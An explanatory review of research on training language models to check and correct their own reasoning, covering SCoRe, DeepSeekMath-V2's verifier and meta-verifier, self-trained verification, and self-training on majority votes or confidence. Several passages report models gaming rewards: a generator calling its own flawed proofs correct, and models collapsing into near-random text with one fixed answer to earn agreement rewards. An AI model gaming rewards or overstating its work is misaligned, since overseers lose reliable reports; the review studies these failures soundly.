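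Neither simple training on examples of successful corrections nor ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer helped much. With both, the model mostly learned to leave its first answer alone. On the training problems, a model can get the same reward by giving its best answer at once and repeating it as it can by learning to correct itself, and repeating is easier to learn.

Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first stage, it trains the second answer while holding the first close to what the untrained model would write, so that there are still errors to correct. In the second stage, it trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

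$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus is $\alpha$ for correcting a wrong answer, $-\alpha$ for replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and zero for repeating the answer.

After this training, revision raised accuracy on MATH from 60.0% to 64.4%. Before, it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so the model had mainly learned when not to change its answer. Revising answers before a vote also worked better than voting on more answers. A vote among 32 unrevised answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers, each revised once, gained 10.5.

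The outside information was an answer checker, which Kumar and colleagues used only in training. They trained one round of revision, so further rounds may work less well. Training only the first answer did not teach the model to correct itself. Its first answers were slightly more accurate than with SCoRe, at 61.8%, but revision lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

### Training a verifier for proofs

In mathematics, rewarding a model for the right final answer can reward faulty reasoning, and proofs often have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained with this reward often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious errors. They therefore trained a verifier to judge the reasoning, then used it to train a generator.

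DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had one of the company's earlier models write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score. If the mathematicians' grade is $s$ and the verifier's score is $s'$, its reward is

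$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward depends on the score but not on the listed flaws. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that misses this, invents a sign error elsewhere and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. Anyone who uses its report to repair the proof will look for an error that doesn't exist.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too. They used these grades to train a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws described in a criticism are real and justify the score. They then retrained the first verifier and multiplied its reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing a flaw lowered the reward even when the score was right.

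The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it. Grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the flaws were real.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The generator's first reward was the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues found that when a generator trained this way was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof in response to outside criticism, but it didn't assess its own proofs as strictly as the verifier did.

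They therefore changed the task. The generator had to write a proof, list its flaws and score it by the same rules as the verifier. If $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's own score, and $m$ the grade for its self-assessment, the reward for a response in the right format is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1. In practice, a false claim would probably also get a low $m$, so it would earn less than the table shows.

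| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but far more for a correct proof than for an admitted failure. It therefore does best if it finds and fixes the flaws in its proof before it finishes.

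If the verifier misses a flaw, the proof gets $s=1$ and the generator earns the full reward for calling it correct. Training will therefore favour convincing but flawed proofs along with correct ones unless the verifier keeps improving, which requires new grades for increasingly difficult proofs.

Having mathematicians grade all of these would have been slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

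1. The verifier assesses each new proof many times.
2. When an assessment reports a flaw, the meta-verifier reviews it several times, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed assessments agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If the meta-verifier confirms no flaw, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or are dropped.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely. The procedure relies on the idea that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is also Leike's argument for giving reviewers an AI assistant. Repeating the assessment helps with flaws that are merely easy to overlook. If one assessment finds a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that 32 independent ones all miss it is about 3%. But if the verifier can't recognise the flaw, all 32 will miss it, and training on the resulting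 label will teach the verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a figure.

### Which results did experts grade?

In the final system, one model writes and checks the proofs. Mathematicians graded its work on the best-known contests, while its own verifier graded some of the other tests.

| Problems | Graded by | Result |
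|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, one partly |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate contest) | Experts | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
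| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad | Its own verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. All of these results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, producing 512 new proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The scores are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the training in self-assessment contributed.

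The verifier's own grades are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek's generator was trained to get high scores from this verifier, and GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison on the 91 problems favours DeepSeek's model. The same problem affects the results on the 31 Olympiad proposals. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and picked the one it scored highest, and these picks got better grades from the verifier than the average attempt. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, but they had trained its self-assessments to match the verifier's scores, so the two would tend to agree even where both were wrong.

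The contests are a fairer test of honesty because experts read the proofs. Every problem the experts counted as fully solved had passed the 64 checks. On the four of the 24 problems that were not fully solved, the model usually pointed out real flaws in its proof. The training was meant to achieve this, but four problems is a small sample.

### Does learning to answer teach judging?

Kumar et al. and Shao et al. both found models that had learned to answer without learning to check. Chen, Wang et al. (2026) studied this directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, and also asked whether learning to check improves answering. They trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for right answers. The other copy also wrote answers, but they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether each answer was right.

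The correct verdicts came from reference answers. Chen and colleagues left out problems on which every attempt was wrong, and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They repeated the experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5. To measure judging, they had the models assess solutions by a separate small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percentages of correct verdicts and correct answers, with changes from the untrained model in brackets.

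| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 (+0.4) | 62.3 (+16.7) | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 (−4.6) | 65.7 (+5.9) | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 (+4.4) | 69.5 (+5.0) | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to answer doesn't improve its judging, while training it to judge does improve its answering. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion well, but those for the largest, 7B, don't. Training the 7B model to answer improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training it to judge did. Training it to judge also left it half a point behind in answering. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the asymmetry disappears in larger models or 7B is an exception.

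The answering columns compare the two kinds of training only with each other, so they don't by themselves show an improvement over the untrained model. But a separate test, in which the smallest model voted among several answers, shows that training to judge improved answering, at least in that model. The copy trained to judge scored 3.0 points higher than the untrained version on MATH, 3.4 higher on a set of olympiad problems and 1.9 higher on a set of science problems called Minerva, with no change on AIME.

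One possible explanation is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking, as Zhou and colleagues suggested. If these models did so, rewarding them for correct verdicts partly trained them to solve the problems.

The copy of the 7B model trained to judge used about 1,150 tokens per answer, while the copy trained to answer used about 4,460 for nearly the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues believe that a model trained to judge checks its work when it is likely to be wrong and skips needless rereading. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the models continue those solutions. The 7B model trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained version, while training to answer barely helped. This suggests that the model could use what it learned from judging partway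 through a solution.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to answer. This was the best method for the smallest and largest models, but the 3B model did just as well when trained only to judge. Other groups have also combined the two. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and verify its solutions at the same time, to remedy what it calls superficial self-reflection. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* trains both skills in a single reinforcement learning process and reports that the trained models can then improve their results by scoring several of their own answers.

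### Why revision loops stall

A model that gives better verdicts may still be unable to explain what is wrong with a solution, and a revision loop needs both the verdict and the explanation. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, studied loops of up to 20 rounds in which a verifier accepts a solution or sends it back with a written criticism. With an untrained verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy barely changed.

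Some of this would happen even if the verifier never became more lenient. Suppose the generator can't solve a problem, and the verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong solution. Over 20 rounds, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Revision can raise that chance, because the generator fixes the faults the verifier flagged but may leave the mistake that makes the solution wrong.

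Reference answers can be used to teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but they don't show where the error is. DeepSeek got this information from experts' grades. Wu and Raghunathan get it from the model itself by showing it a reference solution. Suppose a solution forgets to treat the case $n=0$ separately. A model that reads only this solution may miss the error, but a model that also reads a correct solution that handles $n=0$ only has to notice the difference.

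In their method, called self-trained verification, the same model therefore plays teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem $x$, an attempt $y$ and the reference solution $y^*$, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training reduces

$$D\big(V(\cdot \mid x,y),\; V(\cdot \mid x,y,y^*)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $V$ gives the probabilities of every possible verdict and criticism, $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the last term penalises wrong verdicts. The student writes its own criticisms, and the teacher's probabilities correct them as it goes. Training the student to copy finished criticisms from the teacher brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student then gets no practice in continuing from its own, less informed text.

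### Gains from a better critic

Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on Qwen3-8B, using problems the model rarely or never solved. "Hardest" problems are those it failed in all 32 trial attempts, and "hard" problems are those it solved less than 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Hardest mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hardest science | Hard science |
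|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no verification | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| 8B, trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| 32B, no verification | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

The gain in science is very large and put the 8B model ahead of one with 235 billion parameters. Wu and Raghunathan also say that their verifier roughly doubled accuracy on hard mathematics, but this can be true only of the hardest problems, where accuracy was still only 5.5%. Accuracy on the other hard problems rose by a third.

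Training improved both the verifier's verdicts and its criticisms. When the trained verifier accepted the same share of solutions as the untrained one, three to five times as many of the accepted solutions were right. To measure the criticisms alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with oracle labels, which correctly mark each solution as right or wrong. On the hard problems, the untrained verifier's criticisms then led to a gain of 5.2 points over just saying that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's criticisms added another 3.2 points.

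In the same study, revision worked better than drawing the same number of fresh solutions and picking one that the verifier accepted. The exception was a generator trained only to get its first answer right, which did better with fresh solutions because it had never learned to use criticism.

In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a reward from a meta-verifier had little effect. They used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier because they didn't have DeepSeek's, so this isn't a fair test of DeepSeek's method.

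### Training the generator inside the loop

The trained verifier can also help train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and continued training it inside the loop. There, it received the verifier's criticisms and earned a reward if its final revision was correct.

As expected, the generator became better at revising. With the verifier's help, it reached 27.3% on the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for a generator given the same amount of additional ordinary training. Its first answers, written before any criticism, also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. More ordinary training did not improve first answers.

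Most of the improvement in first answers occurred even without the trained verifier. When the generator criticised its own work, its first-answer score on the two sets combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when the scores were 39.4% without it and 43.3% with it. Wu and Raghunathan say the self-criticism version doesn't use reference solutions, but its reward still depended on the correct final answers, so it doesn't show that a model can improve using only its own judgments.

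### Does the skill carry over to problems without known answers?

Once trained, all these models work without reference answers, but researchers mostly tested them on the kind of problem used in training. In a slightly broader test, Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on the programming problems in MBPP and then evaluated it on HumanEval, where one revision raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%. Without this training, the model gained only 3 points from revising. The skill carried over to new problems, but both sets consist of short Python functions.

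Wu and Raghunathan applied the whole method again to science questions, so their science results don't show transfer from mathematics either. They leave open whether the method would work for code or open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and also leave open whether their method would work in other fields.

Training on known answers also favours problems that the model can sometimes solve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and Chen and colleagues discarded such problems. The model's errors on these problems may be of a kind it has rarely seen in its own work, and a verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem itself will have no reliable solution to compare it with.

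DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to dealing with this, because its verifier was trained on grades for reasoning and doesn't require a known answer. Shao and colleagues chose this approach with open problems in mind. But their mathematicians graded proofs of contest problems, which are known to have solutions of manageable length, and the model still struggled with the hardest of these. Extending the method to research would require experts to grade attempted proofs of statements that nobody has yet proved, and the experts might miss errors too.

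## How far can a model train itself on its own verdicts alone?

The trained verifiers described so far all learned from outside information at some point. Even DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels came from a verifier first trained on mathematicians' grades. In the strictest form of self-training, which researchers call a closed loop, one model starts with a set of problems without answers. It writes the solutions, judges them and supplies every label it trains on, without tools or help from another model.

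The term "self-improvement" often covers much more than a model training on its own verdicts. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision. They allow teacher models, separate verifiers and reward models as long as the process runs automatically. This definition suits developers who want to save human labour. But a teacher model can pass on knowledge that the student lacks, so gains under this definition don't show how much a model can learn from its own judgement.

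### Training towards answers the model already prefers

Training a model on its own verdicts can't create information that the model didn't contain, by a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that such training may still help, because a model may contain knowledge that it often fails to use when it writes an answer. They use the term "sharpening" for training that moves probability towards answers that the model itself scores highly. The score can be a written verdict or some measure of the model's confidence.

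Suppose $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is its own score for that answer. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same kind of reweighting that defines the generation-verification gap, but training makes it permanent. A system that selects among 50 samples must generate all 50 for every question, while a sharpened model tends to give the preferred answer on its first attempt.

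The simplest score is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. With $\beta = 1$, sharpening then squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the model answered "Canberra" with probability 0.4 and otherwise began with "The answer is", followed by Sydney (0.25), Melbourne (0.2) or Canberra (0.15). Squaring raises the short answer "Canberra" to 56%, so a program that picks the most likely token at each step now gets the capital right. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this method always finds the model's most likely answer once that answer has more than half the probability.

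The researchers also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Drawing 50 answers and returning the most probable one often gave better results than picking the most likely token at each step. Training on answers chosen this way also improved the models they tried it on. This works because right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, as the researchers found for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on MATH. But on many problems, the most probable answer is wrong.

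### An example with three answers

Suppose a model answers a problem with A 30% of the time, B nearly all the rest of the time, and C once in a million attempts. Suppose also that each round of training triples the odds of whichever answer the verifier favours.

If A is right and the verifier favours it, A's share rises over three rounds from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92%. If A is right but the verifier favours B, B's share rises from 70% to 98% over the same number of rounds. In both cases the model becomes more consistent and gives itself higher scores, so a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't use either change to tell which case has occurred.

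If C is right, the verifier's verdict on it hardly matters, because a system that draws 100 answers per round has about a one in 10,000 chance of drawing C. Training therefore just moves probability between A and B. The model that Razin and colleagues trained to rank routes was an extreme case, since it never produced a correct route for training to reinforce.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In the worst case, the number of samples that sharpening needs grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the answer the model scores highest. This value is 100 if the model gives that answer 1% of the time, and a million if it gives it once in a million attempts. The limit applies to methods that can only sample answers from the original model and score them. A method that explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples if the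 problems have enough in common. Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, so a model that trains on many related problems may still reach C.

### How close does a closed loop come to training on known answers?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which from what they say. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is a knave and her statement is false, which makes Bob a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

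Google's open model Gemma 3 wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution usually counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it, and the researchers discarded the rest. Training then made the approved solutions more likely relative to the rejected ones. They compared four strategies:

- *Single verification* is one round of this procedure, on puzzles with two or three people.
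- *Revision* has the model criticise and rewrite its rejected solutions up to four times. Training then uses pairs in which a rejected solution became an accepted one.
- *Repeated training* runs the procedure three times on the same puzzles.
- A *curriculum* has one round on puzzles with two or three people, followed by one on puzzles with four or five.

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with two to eight people.

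| Training | Rounds | Source of the verdicts | All puzzles | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Single verification | 1 | Model | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Revision | 1 | Model | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Repeated training | 3 | Model | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Curriculum | 2 | Model | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Single verification | 1 | Oracle labels | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Curriculum | 2 | Model, then oracle labels | 53.3% | 29.8% |
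| Curriculum | 2 | Oracle labels | 53.3% | 28.2% |

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training a model on its own verdicts achieved about 62% of the accuracy gain from oracle (true) labels over the same number of rounds. After one round, the gains were 9.7 points with the model's own verdicts and 15.6 with oracle labels. After two rounds of the curriculum, they were 13.8 and 22.3 points. This share varies between models, and for Qwen2.5-7B, single verification achieved only 16% of the gain. The paper reports that self-training remained 8 to 13 points behind oracle labels, but it compares all four strategies with the 53.3% that oracle labels reached in two rounds, which overstates the gap for the strategies that had only one.

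The ranking of the four strategies is less certain. The 44.1% for repeated training is the best of four results, each with a different approval threshold in the last round, and a closed loop has no known answers to use in choosing the threshold. With the threshold at 60% throughout, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3%, then fell to 42.5%. The curriculum reached 44.8% with a 60% threshold, but between 40.1% and 43.7% when the second round used a different threshold.

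The 12-billion-parameter model came closer to its oracle result. Revision raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, which was 87% of the gain from oracle labels (53.6%). That oracle result used only one round, though, and a second round had added another 6.7 points for the smaller model. The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from its own verdicts and often got worse. Oracle labels raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 12.5%, so it could learn from good labels even though it couldn't produce them.

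A test of the verifiers on 100 solutions helps explain the difference. The 1B model accepted 32% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The 4B model accepted 52% and 42%, respectively. After one round of self-training, it accepted 62% and 18%, which suggests that training on its own verdicts also made them more accurate. But the sample was small and came from the puzzles used in training.

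Self-training on small puzzles helped with larger ones, but only up to a point. In a closed loop, the 4B model never solved more than about 21% of the puzzles with six to eight people, while a second round with oracle labels brought this to about 30%. The 12B model solved 24.4% of these puzzles before training and 27.5% after revision, about as many as after one round with oracle labels (27.0%). The 4B model's gains also came mostly from puzzles it could already solve occasionally, as the sharpening account predicts. Over three rounds of training, its accuracy with a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

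The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of unlabelled reasoning problems, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and did not improve on GSM8K. Training on 40,000 samples added little and lowered some scores.

### Why further rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues ran their loop for three rounds on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the models judged answers in writing, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. When the 7B model judged by multiple choice, the gap almost disappeared after a single round. The results on MATH were similar.

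The gap can fall to zero even if the verifier hasn't become worse. It also shrinks as the model's answers to each problem become more uniform, because filtering can't help on problems that the model always or never solves. Song and colleagues found that multiple-choice verdicts moved many problems to one of these extremes in one round, while written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most problems. That explains why the gap closed faster with multiple choice.

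The variety of answers did fall. The 7B model's coverage rose from round to round with a few samples per problem but fell with many, up to 128, so the model had lost some right answers it used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier failed to recognise these rare answers as correct and that training then settled on wrong ones. Qi and colleagues found that coverage stayed level, perhaps because they drew only 32 samples or trained the models differently. The loop did not noticeably increase the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts in either study.

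### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

A model can also score its answers without reading them, by counting how often it gives each one. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method that uses these counts to train a model on the test questions themselves, without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.

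*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. If training did only this, a single answer from the trained model could at best be as accurate as a majority vote by the original model. *TTRL* reports that its models exceeded this limit and came close to the results of training on the true answers. This is presumably because training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, which can change the majority answers to those questions.

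*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, or the model's most likely answer may be wrong. More samples help only with the first. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among five answers will be wrong 32% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2%.

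*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote also discards information about the other answers. A 51–49 split produces the same label as a 99–1 split, and a correct answer in the minority receives no reward, however good its reasoning is.

When the vote picks a wrong answer, some of the rewards can still be right. Suppose 5 of 16 answers agree on the same wrong result, 3 are right, and the other 8 are wrong in different ways. The 5 matching answers win the vote and are wrongly rewarded, and the 3 right answers wrongly earn nothing. But the other 8 correctly earn nothing, so half of the rewards match what the true label would give. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards from votes can have much the same effect as rewards from known answers, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that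 incorrect votes can still improve reasoning. On this problem, though, training would make the right answer less likely, so any benefit would have to appear on other problems.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards based on votes among its own answers. In each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on other competition problems. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the sets, MATH and older AIME problems, it matched the best results of a model trained on known answers.

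The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly harder problems. On this set, the self-trained model improved as fast as the one trained with known answers for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of that model's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed before it had seen 60% of the problems, while the model trained with known answers kept improving slowly. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the problems.

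As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Since the reward depends only on agreement among the model's answers, a model that always answers "1" earns the full reward on every problem, and this is easier to learn than solving hard problems. The reward works at first because answers that agree are more often right, but the model eventually learns to produce agreement without solving the problems.

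This collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training on that problem no longer changes the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also reports that small training sets prevent collapse. With a large set, training keeps reaching new problems on which the model's answers differ, so it keeps pushing the model towards agreement. However, the gain over a majority vote by the original model was small.

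### Rewards for confidence

*Intuitor*, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards the model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, the vocabulary $V$ contains $|V|$ tokens, and $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $v$ at position $i$. The reward, called self-certainty, is

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\ln\frac{1/|V|}{p_i(v)}$$

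The reward is zero if the model gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a reward of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61. The reward doesn't depend on which token has the higher probability. Training compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did, and makes the more confident answers more likely.

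*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both rewards in long training runs. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions, the reward from votes rose sharply and performance then declined, while the confidence reward made training collapse completely. In these tests, only the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on MATH, remained stable with votes, but it collapsed after about 200 steps with the confidence reward. The larger version of this model collapsed on DAPO, so specialising in mathematics doesn't guarantee stability.

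The two rewards also seem to damage models differently. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Models trained on votes did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge tests, possibly because they had learned to insert a fixed wrong answer after reasoning that was still mostly coherent. Confidence rewards affected other tasks differently because they had concentrated the model's probability on very few tokens. However, Shafayat and colleagues saw nearly random text from models trained on votes, so the reasoning doesn't always stay coherent.

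The early gains don't prove that the votes or confidence scores identified right answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out that gains in such experiments can also come from spurious rewards or from test problems that were in the training data. The puzzles that Qi and colleagues used are better evidence here, since the models still solved few of the larger ones.

### Do some methods avoid the collapse?

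Several methods produce more lasting gains, but many of them add something from outside the loop. The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training at the peak, which they found with a small set of labelled problems. About 1% of the DAPO problems was enough, because the peak came at almost the same step on every test. Without those labels, a developer would have to guess when to stop.

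*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote. One version of *Co-rewarding* uses a separate language model to reword questions, then compares the model's answers across wordings. The new wording adds no information about the answer, but makes it harder for the model to earn a reward by reacting to superficial features of the question.

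In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use three small models from different families. The models answer each problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference for the others. Training this way, without any labels, raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, though the gains levelled off with repeated training. Because one model can correct another's mistakes, this isn't evidence about a single model's judgement.

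It is also unclear how much the method's weighting contributes. Training makes each earlier answer more likely, especially if it did little to predict the last one. This weighting could reinforce mistakes. The models take turns answering last, so the gains may come mainly from training on answers they wrote after seeing the others. Feng and colleagues also report that the generation-verification gap shrank by 26–40%, but a gap can shrink simply because a model's answers vary less, as Song and colleagues' results show.

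Two of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies use only the model's own answers. In one, the original model votes on the answer to every problem before training begins, and the winning answers serve as fixed labels. Answering "1" to every problem then earns almost nothing, because the labels differ from problem to problem. Training was much more stable, and the results were about as good. In the other, the model trained only on the third of the DAPO problems where the original model agreed with itself most. It made three passes through these problems without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on the whole set with known answers.

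Both remedies show that collapse isn't inevitable, but neither gives the model a better source of labels. Fixed labels contain every mistake in the original model's votes. Choosing problems where the model's answers largely agree avoids many mistakes, but it excludes the problems from which the model could learn most. It also still includes problems where the model's answers agree but are wrong.

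### Errors that the generator and verifier share

Apart from random draws, everything in a closed loop comes from the model and the problems. Suppose a model has learned that Ernst Mach was born in Vienna, and nothing in the problems suggests otherwise. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in where Mach was born, Vienna in one and near Brno in the other. If the model and the problems are the same in both worlds, the loop will do the same thing in both and end with the same answer, which must be wrong in one of them. More rounds or more samples would not change this. (The problems can sometimes help. A question that mentions Mach's native Moravia contains information about his birthplace even though it comes without an answer.)

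Mathematics is different because the answer follows from the problem. A model that knows the rules of multiplication has all the information it needs to multiply two ten-digit numbers, even if its first answer is usually wrong. With more computation, the model can find the right answer, and training can then teach it to give that answer sooner. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because what the model knew already implied the answer.

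To find such an answer, the loop still needs a sign that its present answer is wrong, and in a closed loop that sign has to be a disagreement, either between two attempts or between an answer and something else the model believes. Suppose a model multiplies 48 by 52 and gets 2,486, then calculates $50^2 - 2^2$ and gets 2,496. At least one result must be wrong, so the model has a reason to check both. Comparing results like this often exposes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

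A mistake that the generator and verifier share produces no such disagreement. Suppose a model takes the lower of the two middle numbers as the median of any list with an even number of entries. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it will answer 2, approve that answer and give it in nearly every vote. If it occasionally gives the correct answer, 2.5, it will reject it. On these problems the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so every round of training strengthens the mistake. A larger vote or more checks will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

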